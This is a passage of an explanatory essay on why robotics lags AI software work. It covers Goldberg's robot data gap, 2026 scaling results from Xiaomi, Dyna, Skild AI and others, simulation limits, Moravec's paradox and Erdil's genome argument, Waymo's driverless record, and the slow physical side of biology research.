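| Simulation | Computing only | Moderate | Low | High |

Skild AI concludes that no single data source is enough and collects data from all four. Equipment is probably the smaller part of the cost, since the company says it spends three dollars on quality control for every dollar on collection.

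### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from Goldberg's (2025) *Science Robotics* editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*. Goldberg wrote that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the data used to train a large vision-language model. The largest reported set of robot recordings amounted to about one year. He concluded that, at that rate of collection, a general-purpose robot would be 100,000 years away.

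A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would get through about 16 trillion tokens in 100,000 years. DeepSeek trained its larger 2026 model on twice that many, so Goldberg's method would give a gap of about 200,000 years today. He told UC Berkeley News that he had started from the amount of text on the internet, but reading the estimated 300 trillion usable tokens would take 1.8 million years. His figure fits the training data of one model much better than it fits the whole internet.

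The robot side of the comparison has changed far more. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours equal 11.4 years of continuous recording, which cuts the ratio from 100,000 to about 8,800. In August 2026 Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a model trained on more than a million hours of first-person human video, or 114 years, which cuts it to under 900. The largest collection had grown about a hundredfold in a year, although Goldberg counted recordings of robots and Dyna used video of people.

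His forecast also assumed that nobody would hire more people. One hundred thousand years is 877 million hours, which about 440,000 workers could record in a year at 2,000 hours each. At an illustrative $10 an hour, their wages would come to $8.8 billion. With quality control at Skild AI's ratio, the total would be about $35 billion. A large industry could pay that if the resulting robots were good enough. Finding enough varied tasks for the workers might be harder than paying them.

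None of this shows how much data a robot needs, because an hour of reading and an hour of action aren't comparable. A person reads about 5 tokens a second, while one second of Ma and colleagues' recordings contains 480 numbers for the hands, not counting the pictures. By that count, a year of action holds about 90 times as much data as a year of reading. But most of those numbers teach a model very little, because a hand barely moves in a thirtieth of a second and the model can predict them from the numbers just before them.

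Robot models can also build on existing models. Xiaomi started with a vision-language model that could already recognise a shoe and understand an instruction to put it away, so the recordings only had to teach it how to move. Goldberg would reply that movement is the difficult part, and he expects robots to need much more data than chatbots. But 100,000 hours is about as long as a person has been awake by the age of 20, and most 20-year-olds can do many things with their hands. Varying the hours of recordings and measuring what the robots can do would be a better way to find out how much data they need.

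### What more hours have achieved

There are four such measurements for the 2026 models. Their developers ran all the tests themselves, and the tests differ too much to rank the models by these percentages.

| Model | Hours of recordings before final training | Test on robots | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 20,000 | Four familiar jobs in new places with new objects | 75% |
| HumanWAM-Goal, from Ma and colleagues | 60,600 | 20 jobs with no demonstrations | 30.5% |
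| Skild S1 | 100,000 | New jobs, after watching one video of each | 66% of steps |
| DYNA-2 | 1 million | 14 jobs, after further training on robot data | 53% |

Xiaomi's researchers tested the effect of data most directly. They trained copies of one model on 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of gripper recordings, gave each copy the same second stage of training, and had it put away shoes, pack bags, and tidy tables and sofas. A copy with no gripper recordings succeeded 26% of the time. The rate was 53% with 2,500 hours and 75% with 20,000. On the shoes alone, it rose from zero to 75%. The last doubling of data added 6 percentage points across all the tasks. The rate was still rising at 20,000 hours, but the researchers stopped there because they ran short of computing power, so the test doesn't show what Xiaomi's other 80,000 hours contributed.

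Xiaomi Robotics also tried four jobs that were missing from its robot data, including refilling a printer and loading a washing machine. After an average of less than 10 hours of demonstrations per job, its model succeeded in 75% of attempts, compared with 40% for π0.5, an earlier model from the company Physical Intelligence. Each model made ten attempts per job. According to the project page, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), four times as many demonstrations raised the overall rate to 85%, but success at refilling the printer fell from seven attempts in ten to six, a difference too small to mean much.

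Robots do worse when they have to combine skills in new ways. On RoboCasa365, a benchmark of simulated kitchen tasks, Xiaomi's model completed 80% of the simple tasks it had seen in training but 32% of the longer tasks it hadn't seen. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 completed 51% of the simple tasks and 1.7% of the longer ones.

Training on video of people helps robots mainly when their surroundings change. Ma and colleagues trained models on 100 to 50,000 hours of such video and tested them on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated set of 50 two-handed tasks. In scenes like those in the robot demonstrations, the success rate stayed between 87% and 89% however much video they used. When the lighting, background, clutter and table height varied at random, more video raised the success rate from 21.5% to 42.9%. The researchers also compared two models on real robots, each trained on 50 demonstrations per task. After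 a change of tablecloth or lighting, the model that had also trained on 50,000 hours of human video succeeded in 67.5% of attempts, compared with 2.5% for the other.

The score in the randomised test rose by about 8 points for each tenfold increase in hours of video. If that rate held, reaching 90% would take another six tenfold increases, or more than 40 billion hours (about 5 million years) of video, so more video alone could not realistically get robots there. Better training methods raised the score much faster. With almost the same human video, it rose to 68.9% after extra footage from wrist cameras and longer training on the robot demonstrations, among other changes. A larger model that also learned from 14,600 hours of robot recordings, and received a picture of the desired result, scored 84.6%.

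Ma and colleagues also found that 1,000 hours of human video prepared a model better than 5,000 hours of robot recordings, probably because the video covers many more places and activities. *HumanScale* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion by measuring how accurately models predict a robot's movements. Goldberg's gap counts only data that includes robot motion commands, so it leaves out human video, the most plentiful source that proved useful. Robots still needed the robot recordings to work without any demonstrations, but adding human video raised success on 20 real tasks from 20% to 30.5%.

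Dyna's results cover the widest range. According to topicqueue, success on 14 jobs rose from 20% to 28%, 45% and 53% as the human video grew from 1,000 hours to a million in tenfold steps. Individual skills may not improve at every step, though the company says that performance improves smoothly with every added hour. Robots failed every time to turn a key in a lockbox with 100,000 hours of video or less, but succeeded 90% of the time with a million. A customer who wants a particular skill therefore can't tell from the average how much more data it will take.

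People show Skild AI's S1 model a job in one video instead of describing it in writing, and the robot then does the job without any change to the model's parameters. After 100,000 hours of training, S1 completed 66% of the steps in unfamiliar jobs, while a version that received written instructions completed 9%. On familiar jobs, with only 1,000 hours of training, the version with written instructions had done slightly better. Skild AI thinks videos remove the ambiguity of language. S1 had never practised potting a plant, but the robot made its first attempt 11 minutes after the recording began.

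That is a big improvement in how quickly a robot can start on a new job, but people stepped in after each failure so that the test could continue. If every step succeeded 66% of the time, independently of the others, a robot working alone would finish a ten-step job in 1.6% of attempts. The true figure may be higher, since S1 often tries again after a mistake. The robot company Generalist has reported similar progress on short tasks. The Rundown AI says Generalist's GEN-1.5 model averaged 59% success on ten simple tasks after seeing 3 to 12 seconds of a demonstration.

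### Predicting the hands but not the paper

Training on more video doesn't improve everything a model learns equally. In *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*, Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026) trained world models, which predict how a scene will look after a given movement, on between 300 and 30,000 hours of first-person video. They measured how closely the predicted outlines of hands and handled objects matched the real ones.

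The model's predictions of both hands and objects improved with more data, but its object predictions improved more slowly and stayed far less accurate. In one example, it placed a person's hands almost perfectly but got the shape of the paper they were folding wrong throughout. When the researchers gave the model a drawing of the skeleton of the hands and arms, it predicted hands better with 1,000 hours of data than it had with 30,000 hours and no drawing.

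Training that put more weight on the handled objects improved the models' predictions of them, but a large gap remained. Dong and colleagues conclude that closing it will depend on how developers train models as well as on the amount of video. Their models predict video and don't control robots, and a robot that can see the paper it is folding may correct itself without predicting every crease. But such a model would give robots poor practice at folding, packing or any other task in which the object matters more than the hands.

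### Practice on real robots

A robot that fails a quarter of the time is of little use in most homes or factories. Language models first learned by imitation, then became more reliable by practising tasks and having their attempts scored. Robots can do the same, but every attempt takes up a machine.

In 2016, a Google team led by Sergey Levine used up to 14 robot arms to make more than 800,000 attempts at grasping objects in bins over two months. A thousand software sandboxes running five-minute attempts would reach that number in under three days. The team had also chosen a task that resets itself, because a robot can drop the object back into the bin and try again. Even so, the grippers wore down unevenly, and by the end the robots no longer matched.

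For most household jobs, somebody has to reset the scene before a robot can try again, for example by unfolding the shirt, emptying the washing machine or sweeping up the broken glass. Under the earlier assumptions of two minutes per attempt and $35 an hour, 800,000 attempts would take 14 robots 79 days of nonstop work and cost more than $900,000.

Somebody or something also has to judge each attempt. A sensor in the gripper can detect whether it is holding an object, but judging a half-packed suitcase is harder. Developers usually have people label examples of good and bad work, which is expensive. RynnValue, which topicqueue describes, avoids most of the labelling. It learns from recordings to estimate the time left in a task, and the time stamp on each frame supplies the right answer. During practice, an estimate that keeps falling means the robot is making progress. The developers also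 shuffled the order of the frames in training so that the model would detect when a robot was losing progress.

They report that practising with this reward raised a robot's success rate from 52.5% to 72.5%. Xiaomi got about the same gain from increasing its recordings eightfold, from 2,500 hours to 20,000. But the robot still failed more than a quarter of its attempts. Like any imperfect verifier, a judge that learns from pictures can also reward mistakes it doesn't detect, such as a shirt's sleeves being tangled underneath.

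### Practice in simulation

In simulation, nobody has to reset the scene or replace what breaks. Checking is also easier, because the simulator records where every object is and a program can use this to test whether, say, a cup is on a plate. Simulation works very well for tasks that consist mostly of moving the robot's own body.

Skild AI taught its model to play soccer this way. The company's *Physical Self-Play* (2026) describes a robot that played against recent versions of itself, with scoring as its only objective. In its first simulated months it could barely walk, and later it learned to get up after a fall. Because its opponents improved along with it, they were always at about its level. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) reports that the model had more than 140 simulated years of play before it played on real robots. That is 1.2 million hours, more than all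 of Dyna's video, and nobody had to wear a camera to collect it. Before the matches, however, the robot trained on drills based on human movement.

Handling objects is much harder to simulate than running. Goldberg explains that the result of a grip depends on exactly which edges touch, how far soft materials give way and how rough the surfaces are on a microscopic scale. Nobody can measure all of this precisely, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a real glass of water, even if the simulation it learned from looks convincing.

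GAUGE, another project in topicqueue's newsletter, measured these errors. It compared three widely used simulators, Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton, with the measured movements of real objects in 14 families of tasks. None was accurate for every family. The largest errors came from sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and soft solid objects, so simulated practice is least reliable for work such as laundry and packing soft goods. Six video-generating models did no better at the physics, producing wrong accelerations and transfers of momentum.

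A developer can still train a robot in an inaccurate simulator and then correct it with some practice on real objects. But the fewer real attempts the simulator replaces, the more the developer spends on physical practice, and a robot's attempt still costs much more than a software agent's.

### More data or more engineering

Roboticists disagree about whether larger models and more data will solve these problems. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the robotics researcher Kyle Vedder predicts that robots will develop as language models did, with large-scale imitation first and reinforcement learning in simulation second. Vedder agrees that robotics has no ready-made stock of data like the internet, and that imitation alone leaves robots unreliable. People could correct a robot's mistakes until it mastered a task, but they would have to start again with each new one.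 Vedder proposes rebuilding real scenes in a conventional physics simulator, letting the robot practise there and then returning it to the real world.

Vedder cites GPT-6 Astra as evidence that general models are beginning to learn physical skills. OpenAI trained it partly on first-person video and data from teleoperated robots, and it can control robots on basic tasks without further training. This supports the first half of the prediction better than the second. Vedder is highly confident in simulated practice but presents it as a research agenda, which relies on conventional simulators of the kind GAUGE found inaccurate for impacts and cloth.

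Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually beat hand-built methods, but disagrees about how soon. He would combine learned models with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering. This uses separate modules for jobs such as planning a path, based on geometry and physics, which engineers can test and repair one at a time. Such a robot can be reliable enough to sell while its skills are still narrow. The recordings it makes while working then improve it and help it learn related skills. His examples are Waymo's driverless taxis and the package-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded.

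Ambi's machines show what the approach can do. Over four years they sorted more than 100 million packages and collected 22 years of recordings, or about 520 packages per hour of recording. Goldberg says they drop a package a few times an hour, and people help when that happens. If "a few" means three, the machines succeed about 99.4% of the time. No general model in the 2026 tests comes close to that on a new job. But Ambi's machines do only one kind of work in one kind of place, so their recordings are of little use for training a robot to do laundry. Goldberg says the recordings did help the company move from sorting packages to stacking them.

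Other leading roboticists divided along the same lines in a debate in Atlanta in May 2025. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published the debate that August as *Data will solve robotics and automation*, and MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* gives the main arguments. Daniela Rus said that clean physical models stop working once a robot leaves a controlled setting. Russ Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples, and said that as the number of demonstrations grew, it became able to recover from mistakes without anyone programming it to. Leslie Kaelbling, on the other side, warned of systems that work "until they suddenly don't". Animesh Garg wanted to combine the two approaches, and said that robots trained only on raw data had struggled with unusual cases that a model with some physics in it could predict.

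The results of 2026 have weakened Goldberg's argument about quantity. Developers found cheaper kinds of data, collected a hundred times more of it, and got better robots. His argument about reliability holds up better. The general models still fail between a quarter and two thirds of the time in the tests above, and they improve by a few points with each doubling or tenfold increase in data. Goldberg said in 2025 that robot surgeons and butlers were more than ten years away. These results came later, but they don't refute him.

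Both sides have a commercial interest, since Goldberg's company sells engineered robots and most of the strongest evidence for scale comes from companies that sell scaled models. An outside test of Dyna's curve would help most. Dyna first tried its model on 39 tasks without any robot training, and topicqueue notes that 27 of them come from a public dataset, so another laboratory could repeat a good part of the test with its own models. The most useful result would be the pattern of remaining failures. If they are spread evenly across tasks, more video may gradually remove them, but if they cluster where cloth bends and parts collide, as the work on simulators and world models suggests, robots will probably need more practice on real objects at real-world speed.

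## Whether physical skill is harder in itself

Robots may lag behind software because they have few recordings to learn from and practice slowly. Another explanation is that seeing and moving are harder than office work and look easy only because people inherit a talent for them. If robots mainly lack recordings, they should improve quickly as companies collect more, but if the skills themselves are harder, robots may need far more data than language models did, or learning methods nobody has found yet.

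### Moravec's paradox

The second explanation comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. He wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests and checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. AI researchers call this Moravec's paradox.

*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes how computers progressed faster at reasoning than at physical tasks. By 1965, programs could prove geometry theorems and solve calculus problems. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected their computers to television cameras and robot arms. The reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Two decades later, Carnegie Mellon University had built two desk-sized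 computers that played chess at the level of the world's top 100 players, but roboticists could still build only an unreliable machine for moving the pieces.

Moravec's explanation is that animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain have become very efficient at both. Rational thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it, so machines can match them fairly easily. People tend to overlook the older skills because almost everyone has them.

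Hans Moravec estimated from the circuitry of the retina that a computer would need a billion calculations per second to do the retina's work and ten trillion to do the whole brain's. He reckoned that the average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic and a million times worse at perception and movement. In his later essay *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he imagines rewiring the brain into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second. That brain could do a trillion calculations a second, whereas a person working by hand gets through about one digit a second. Early computers looked powerful because people compared them with the brain at arithmetic, for which it is very badly organised.

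Moravec expected faster computers to close the gap. He thought a billion calculations per second would be enough for the first general-purpose robots, which would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals sometime between 2000 and 2010. Computers reached that speed, but the robots did not appear. A single H100, a chip many AI developers use, has at least 100,000 times that processing power, so a lack of computing power can't fully explain their absence. Moravec was closer about methods, predicting that in the 2020s robots would rehearse a job many times in simulation before attempting it in a real kitchen.

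### Erdil's argument from the genome

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, considers Moravec's evolutionary explanation inadequate as stated, because basic communication is also an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. His own version is about how the brain learns, and starts with how little information people inherit.

The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each counts as a one-byte parameter, the brain holds 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possible values, which comes to 750 megabytes (Erdil gives 400). The genome is therefore more than 100,000 times too small to list the strength of every connection. It can specify only the brain's general layout, its method of learning and some basic instincts, and people have to learn the rest during their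 lives.

Erdil then estimates how much computing that learning takes. Each synapse fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and a person lives for about a billion seconds before the age of 30:

10^14 synapses × (1 to 100) firings per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^23 to 10^25 operations

He says leading AI models already train with at least that much computing and far more data than a person ever receives. If people are still better at some tasks, their brains must have better learning methods for those tasks. Evolution would have produced such methods only for skills that are old and very valuable for survival and reproduction. Perception and movement meet both conditions, but abstract reasoning is too new, and communicating well has little value when everyone else does it badly.

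The lifetime estimate is rough, since a synapse only resembles an artificial parameter and the range for its firing rate spans a factor of 100. The argument about the genome is much firmer, because the gap is so large. But the genome can evidently encode some innate ability to move, since a foal can stand within hours of birth.

Erdil uses this account to predict that the larger the gap between the median person and the best, given equal training time, the sooner AI will automate a task. He calls this rule one signal among many. His reasoning is that people differ little in traits that natural selection has acted on for a long time. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as somebody else's, but one mathematician may easily be ten times as productive as another. People judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers exceed the average, so they think chess is harder than walking.

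| Work | When Erdil expects automation | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research | Early | A recent skill with large gaps between researchers, though good data are scarce |
| Software engineering | Early | A recent skill with plentiful data |
| Novels, music, digital art | Early | Plentiful data and large gaps between artists |
| Parts of senior management that people can do remotely | Early in part | Very large gaps, but little data, and people will probably keep the posts for social and legal reasons |
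| Car repair, plumbing, surgery | Late | Each demands dexterity and close perception |

He doesn't put every in-person job in the late group. Teachers and pharmacists usually work in person, but their jobs require little dexterity.

Two years later, the forecasts for mathematics and software look very good, but they are weak evidence for the evolutionary argument because the arguments from data, retries and checking lead to the same forecasts. Novel writing is a better test because Erdil expects AI to automate it early, while Douglas's argument about checking implies that this will happen late.

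The rule is also hard to apply because the size of the gap depends on how people measure it. The fastest sprinter in the world runs less than twice as fast as a fit amateur, so running looks like a skill with little variation when measured by speed, even though the sprinter would win every race.

### How many recordings would be enough

Bricken gave Patel the evolutionary explanation in May 2025 and mentioned that robot hands still had difficulty opening a door. Douglas replied that the real cause was the lack of recorded human movement, by which he meant motion capture of the daily lives of a "reasonable fraction of the human population".

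Someone who reads for two hours a day between the ages of 5 and 20 takes in about 200 million tokens. DeepSeek's larger model trained on 33 trillion, about 160,000 times as many. If robots needed the same multiple of the 100,000 hours that a 20-year-old has been awake, they would need 16 billion hours of recordings, or 16,000 times the million hours that Dyna Robotics used. Recording one person in a hundred worldwide for 16 hours a day would produce that much in less than two weeks.

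The comparison is crude, partly because children also learn language by listening. But it suggests that the 2026 robot results are a poor test of Douglas's claim, since nobody has come near the amount of data he described.

Douglas and Erdil are also closer than they first appear. Erdil expects early automation of tasks where evolution has given people little advantage and developers can give a model much more data than a person sees in a lifetime, so he too counts data as a cause. They disagree about how much data a robot needs to make up for the advantage people inherit in physical skills.

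### Narayanan's objection

Narayanan, who debated Cotra, argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks, rate how hard each one is for people and for AI, and check whether the two ratings are related. He thinks researchers see a pattern because they ignore tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as playing tic-tac-toe, and tasks that are very hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or stock prices.

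Moravec's paradox can appear to hold only because of which tasks researchers discuss. Suppose there are 400 tasks: 100 are easy for both people and AI, 100 are hard for both, 100 are easy only for people, and 100 are easy only for AI. How hard a task is for people is then unrelated to how hard it is for AI. But suppose researchers discuss only 10 tasks from each of the first two groups, and all the tasks from the other two. They would then discuss 110 tasks that people find hard, of which 100 are easy for AI, so the paradox would appear to hold for 91% of them.

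Narayanan also denies that reasoning is easy for machines. Moravec praised programs such as STRIPS, a planning system from the 1970s that worked out how to stack blocks. Such programs work only in narrow settings with complete rules, as in chess. Reasoning about law or scientific research requires common sense, which believers in Moravec's paradox consider hard for AI. Narayanan speculates that the real limits on reasoning may be a lack of knowledge and of ways to check answers, since no AI can write millions of legal arguments and immediately learn which are good.

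His first objection seriously weakens the paradox as a general law, but it doesn't explain away the lag in robotics. Robots are worse at plumbing than software agents are at programming, whichever other tasks researchers choose to discuss. His second objection fits what has happened within office work, where models solved famous problems in mathematics but judged research proposals little better than chance. Evolution can't easily account for that difference, since both skills are recent.

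Narayanan thinks the paradox also gives false comfort about robots. People who believe physical skill is inherently hard may assume progress will be gradual, when it could be sudden.

### Physical work that machines already do

Machines already do some physical work very well, and the kinds they do can help to show which explanation is right.

Robots were doing factory work before AI could do much office work. In 1991 Moravec listed their profitable uses as spray painting, spot welding cars and assembling electronics, and said that their computers were about powerful enough to simulate an insect's nervous system. These robots worked because engineers controlled the surroundings. If every car body stops at the same point on the line, a welding robot can repeat stored movements without recognising anything or learning from data. Physical work is therefore hard for machines when the objects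 or surroundings vary, as they do for a plumber in an unfamiliar kitchen, and not because it needs precise, forceful movement. This is consistent with both explanations, since evolution prepared people for varied surroundings and covering them takes more recordings.

Computer vision is a better test of Moravec's argument. Sight is among the oldest skills and has been under intense natural selection, so the argument implies that it should be one of the hardest for machines. That seemed right for decades. Erdil notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but couldn't outline the cats in a photograph as well as people until the 2010s.

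Narayanan recounts that performance at recognising objects rose sharply around 2012 and 2013. In 2012 a neural network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs cut the error rate in the ImageNet recognition contest from about 26% to 15%. Narayanan points out that researchers had worked out most of the underlying ideas in the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared, but that the breakthrough came only once people used graphics chips for AI. Object recognition, an old skill in evolutionary terms, thus became tractable once there were enough chips and labelled examples.

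This is evidence for Douglas's view, but labelling photographs was unusually easy. People had already put millions of them on the internet, and anyone can say in seconds whether a picture shows a cat. No one can label a video with the exact position and force of every finger that quickly. Also, recognising a cup is only part of what a one-year-old does when reaching for it.

### Driverless cars

Driving requires perception and movement in surroundings that nobody fully controls. It is the largest test of the two explanations so far.

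Driverless taxis took a long time to develop. According to Narayanan, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago. Waymo (2023) announced its first million miles without a human driver only in February 2023. Ridership then grew rapidly, from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The forecasting site FutureSearch cites a spokesperson's figure of more than half a million in November 2026, well short of the million a week that Waymo (2025) had hoped to reach by the end of that year.

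Joshua Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that Waymo covers 15 American cities. Driverless taxis work, but they are not yet clearly profitable. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several other businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026.

The safety record has improved as the cars have driven further. The first row of this table comes from eWeek, the second from Waymo (2026) in February, the third from Quartz (2026), and the last from the safety data on Waymo's website.

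| Driverless miles in total | Reduction in serious-injury crashes, compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| 56 million | 85% |
| 127 million | 90% |
| More than 220 million (to March 2026) | 94% |
| 271 million (to June 2026) | 95% |

These figures don't give a clean learning curve, because each total includes all the earlier miles and the company kept adding cities. By the latest figure, Waymo's cars had 3 serious-injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the count depends partly on luck, but even 9 would have been a reduction of about 85%. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 12 crashes that set off an airbag, compared with an expected 241, a reduction of 95%. The reduction was only 41% for crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another.

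Waymo calculated these reductions itself from crash reports it must file with federal regulators. It adjusted the human crash rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most and excluded freeways from those rates. Quartz adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, which makes driverless taxis a little like factory robots.

People also still help Waymo's cars. In California, remote staff assisted them 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, about once every 200 miles or 4 times per 100 rides (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

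Several features make driving easier to automate than plumbing. A driver controls little more than steering and speed, whereas the format Ma and colleagues used for two-handed work needs 16 numbers at every moment. A car can record what it encounters while carrying paying passengers. Engineers can replay a difficult moment in a simulator, which works fairly well for driving because simulators are worst at modelling objects that collide or bend, and a good driver avoids touching anything. A crash is also a clear failure, although crashes are too rare to learn from quickly.

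Erdil's rule doesn't separate the two jobs nearly as well. Most adults learn to drive competently, so the gap between the median driver and the best looks small, as it does in other skills that rely on perception and movement. The rule would therefore predict that driving is automated late, alongside plumbing. An evolutionary theorist could reply that driving is a recent invention, and that engineers built roads and cars to be simple to use.

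Waymo's record also offers some support for the view that people learn movement more efficiently than machines do. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while the first row of the table covers 56 million miles, which would take an American who drives 12,000 miles a year more than 4,600 years. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the teenager has already spent 16 years learning to see and move, and Waymo's cars may have been safe long before they had driven that far.

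Freeways have been harder for Waymo's self-driving cars. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways. The cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and a video had shown one trying to pass a police traffic break, according to Brian Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all five areas where it had offered it: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Earlier in the year, it had halted freeway trips for more than two months.

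The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes the general problem as cars meeting situations they have no script for. Both explanations can account for this. Construction zones are rare and their layouts vary, so even a large fleet records few examples of each. But a human driver can usually understand an arrangement of cones they have never seen before, which suggests that people have something more than a larger stock of examples.

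### Observations that would separate the explanations

If missing data is the main cause, old and new physical skills should be about equally hard for a robot with equal practice in both. If evolution is the main cause, the oldest skills should be the hardest. Running is far older than folding laundry, yet Skild AI's robots learned to run, play soccer and get up after a fall mainly through simulated practice, while cloth is still hard to simulate and hard for robots to handle. This favours the missing-data explanation, but not decisively, because folding a shirt also uses older abilities such as gripping and touch.

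A second kind of evidence is how quickly robots improve with more recordings. Dyna's average success rate rose by about 11 percentage points for each tenfold increase in human video, reaching 53% at a million hours. If that rate held, reaching 90% would take about 2.3 billion hours. At the slower rate in Ma and colleagues' simulated tests, it would take about 40 billion. The table compares both estimates with the experience of a person aged 20.

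| What the model learns | Training data | Multiple of one person's experience |
|---|---|---|
| Language (DeepSeek's larger model) | 33 trillion tokens | 160,000 |
| Movement, at Dyna's rate | 2.3 billion hours | 23,000 |
| Movement, at Ma and colleagues' rate | 40 billion hours | 400,000 |

The multiple for language falls between the two for movement, so these results don't clearly show that movement takes more data to learn than language, but they don't rule it out either. Success rates rarely follow a straight line for that long, better training methods have already improved on the slower curve, and a robot that succeeds 90% of the time is much less reliable than a person at most household jobs.

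Researchers could get a more direct answer by training one robot model on the same number of recorded hours of two jobs, one that uses an ancient skill, such as picking fruit, and one that uses a recent skill, such as soldering. The jobs would have to be similar in length, in how precisely the hands must move and in how much the objects bend. If the robot needed many times more hours to learn to pick fruit, that would be strong evidence for Moravec and Erdil's view that evolution is the obstacle. If it learned both at about the same speed, progress in robotics would depend mainly on how quickly companies can record people at work.

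## Biology: experiments that cannot be hurried

Douglas also expected slower progress in biology than in software, partly because cells take time to grow. This reason applies to only part of the field, because biologists do much of their work at a computer.

### Digital and physical biology

Biology includes digital tasks, such as searching a genetic database, counting cells in a photograph and designing a molecule on screen, and physical ones, such as growing cells, dosing mice and giving a drug to patients. The table shows how each task fares on the tests of retries, records and checking.

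| Work | Time for another attempt | Records to learn from | How people check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching genetic databases | Minutes | Billions of protein sequences | Quickly for a match, slowly for what the sequence does |
| Reading slides and scans | Seconds | Many labelled images | Against an expert's label |
| Designing a protein | Hours | Many known structures, fewer tested designs | A laboratory test that takes weeks |
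| Growing and treating cells | Days or weeks | Published results, with few of the failures | Repeated measurements |
| Animal studies | Months | Fewer results, mostly from small groups | Comparing groups of animals |
| Human trials | Years | Fewer still | Comparing groups of patients |

Even the digital part of biology is less orderly than software. Laura Luebbert, who builds tools for tracking viral outbreaks, wrote in a 2026 post for Anthropic that coding agents advanced faster than biology agents because software has standard tools and quick tests, while biology offers "few simple and verifiable yet meaningful rewards". Her team gave AI agents 120 requests for viral sequences from a public database, each with a known answer. The agents' average accuracy ranged from 16.9% to 91.3%. One request about Ebola should have produced 266 sequences, but Claude Sonnet 4 returned 106, then 15, then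 5. A family tree built from one of these incomplete sets dated the origin of the 2014 outbreak to 1922.

The team then wrote a program that retrieves the sequences the same way every time, and every agent scored above 90% with it. Better software can therefore remove many of the obstacles in digital biology, and AI is good at writing software.

### What slows the physical part

Many human cells grown in a dish divide about once a day, so a thousand cells need about ten days to become a million. *E. coli* bacteria can divide every 20 minutes and do the same in under four hours, which is one reason biologists use bacteria when they can. A generation of mice takes about three months.

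Results are also noisy. Two dishes of cells treated in the same way rarely give the same reading, and repeating the experiment helps only slowly, because halving the error takes four times as many dishes. The same arithmetic sets the size of a clinical trial. A common rule of thumb for the number of patients in each group is:

n = 16 × (σ/δ)²

Here δ is the average improvement the drug produces and σ is the typical difference between one patient and another. A trial of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting the drug's effect. If the effect is a fifth of the typical difference between patients, each group needs 400 people. If it is four fifths, each group needs 25.

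Many measurements destroy the sample. To see which genes are active in a cell, a biologist usually has to break it open, so nobody can measure that cell again after giving it a drug. Biologists instead compare treated cells with untreated ones, and any differences the cells had before treatment add noise to the comparison.

A patient whose lungs have scarred for a year on a drug that failed can't go back and spend that year on a different one. Researchers therefore assign patients to groups at random and compare the groups, and each patient usually provides only one attempt. Before testing a drug in patients, researchers also need laboratory and animal tests to suggest that it is reasonably safe.

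Testing Wei's diet of bison and broccoli would involve nearly all of these problems. The diet takes seconds to propose, but researchers would have to persuade thousands of people to eat it and thousands more to eat normally, then wait years for enough heart attacks and cancers to compare the two groups.

Researchers could save time by measuring cholesterol after three months, but cholesterol is a stand-in for health and can mislead in the same way as a faulty verifier. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter et al., 2007) reports a trial of a heart drug in 15,067 patients. The drug raised "good" cholesterol by 72% and lowered "bad" cholesterol by 25%, yet the death rate was 58% higher among patients who took it. A model rewarded for improving cholesterol would have learned to propose drugs like this one.

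### How much a faster half helps

Suppose a drug project takes ten years. Researchers spend six of them growing cells, studying animals and following patients, and four on reading, design and analysis. If AI does the reading, design and analysis 100 times faster, that work shrinks to about two weeks, but the project still takes slightly more than six years.

The general formula is known as Amdahl's law, after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl:

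Speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

Here f is the share of the original time that nobody can shorten, and s is how many times faster the rest becomes. If f is 0.6 and s is 100, the project takes 0.6 + 0.4/100 = 0.604 of its original time, which makes it about 1.7 times faster.

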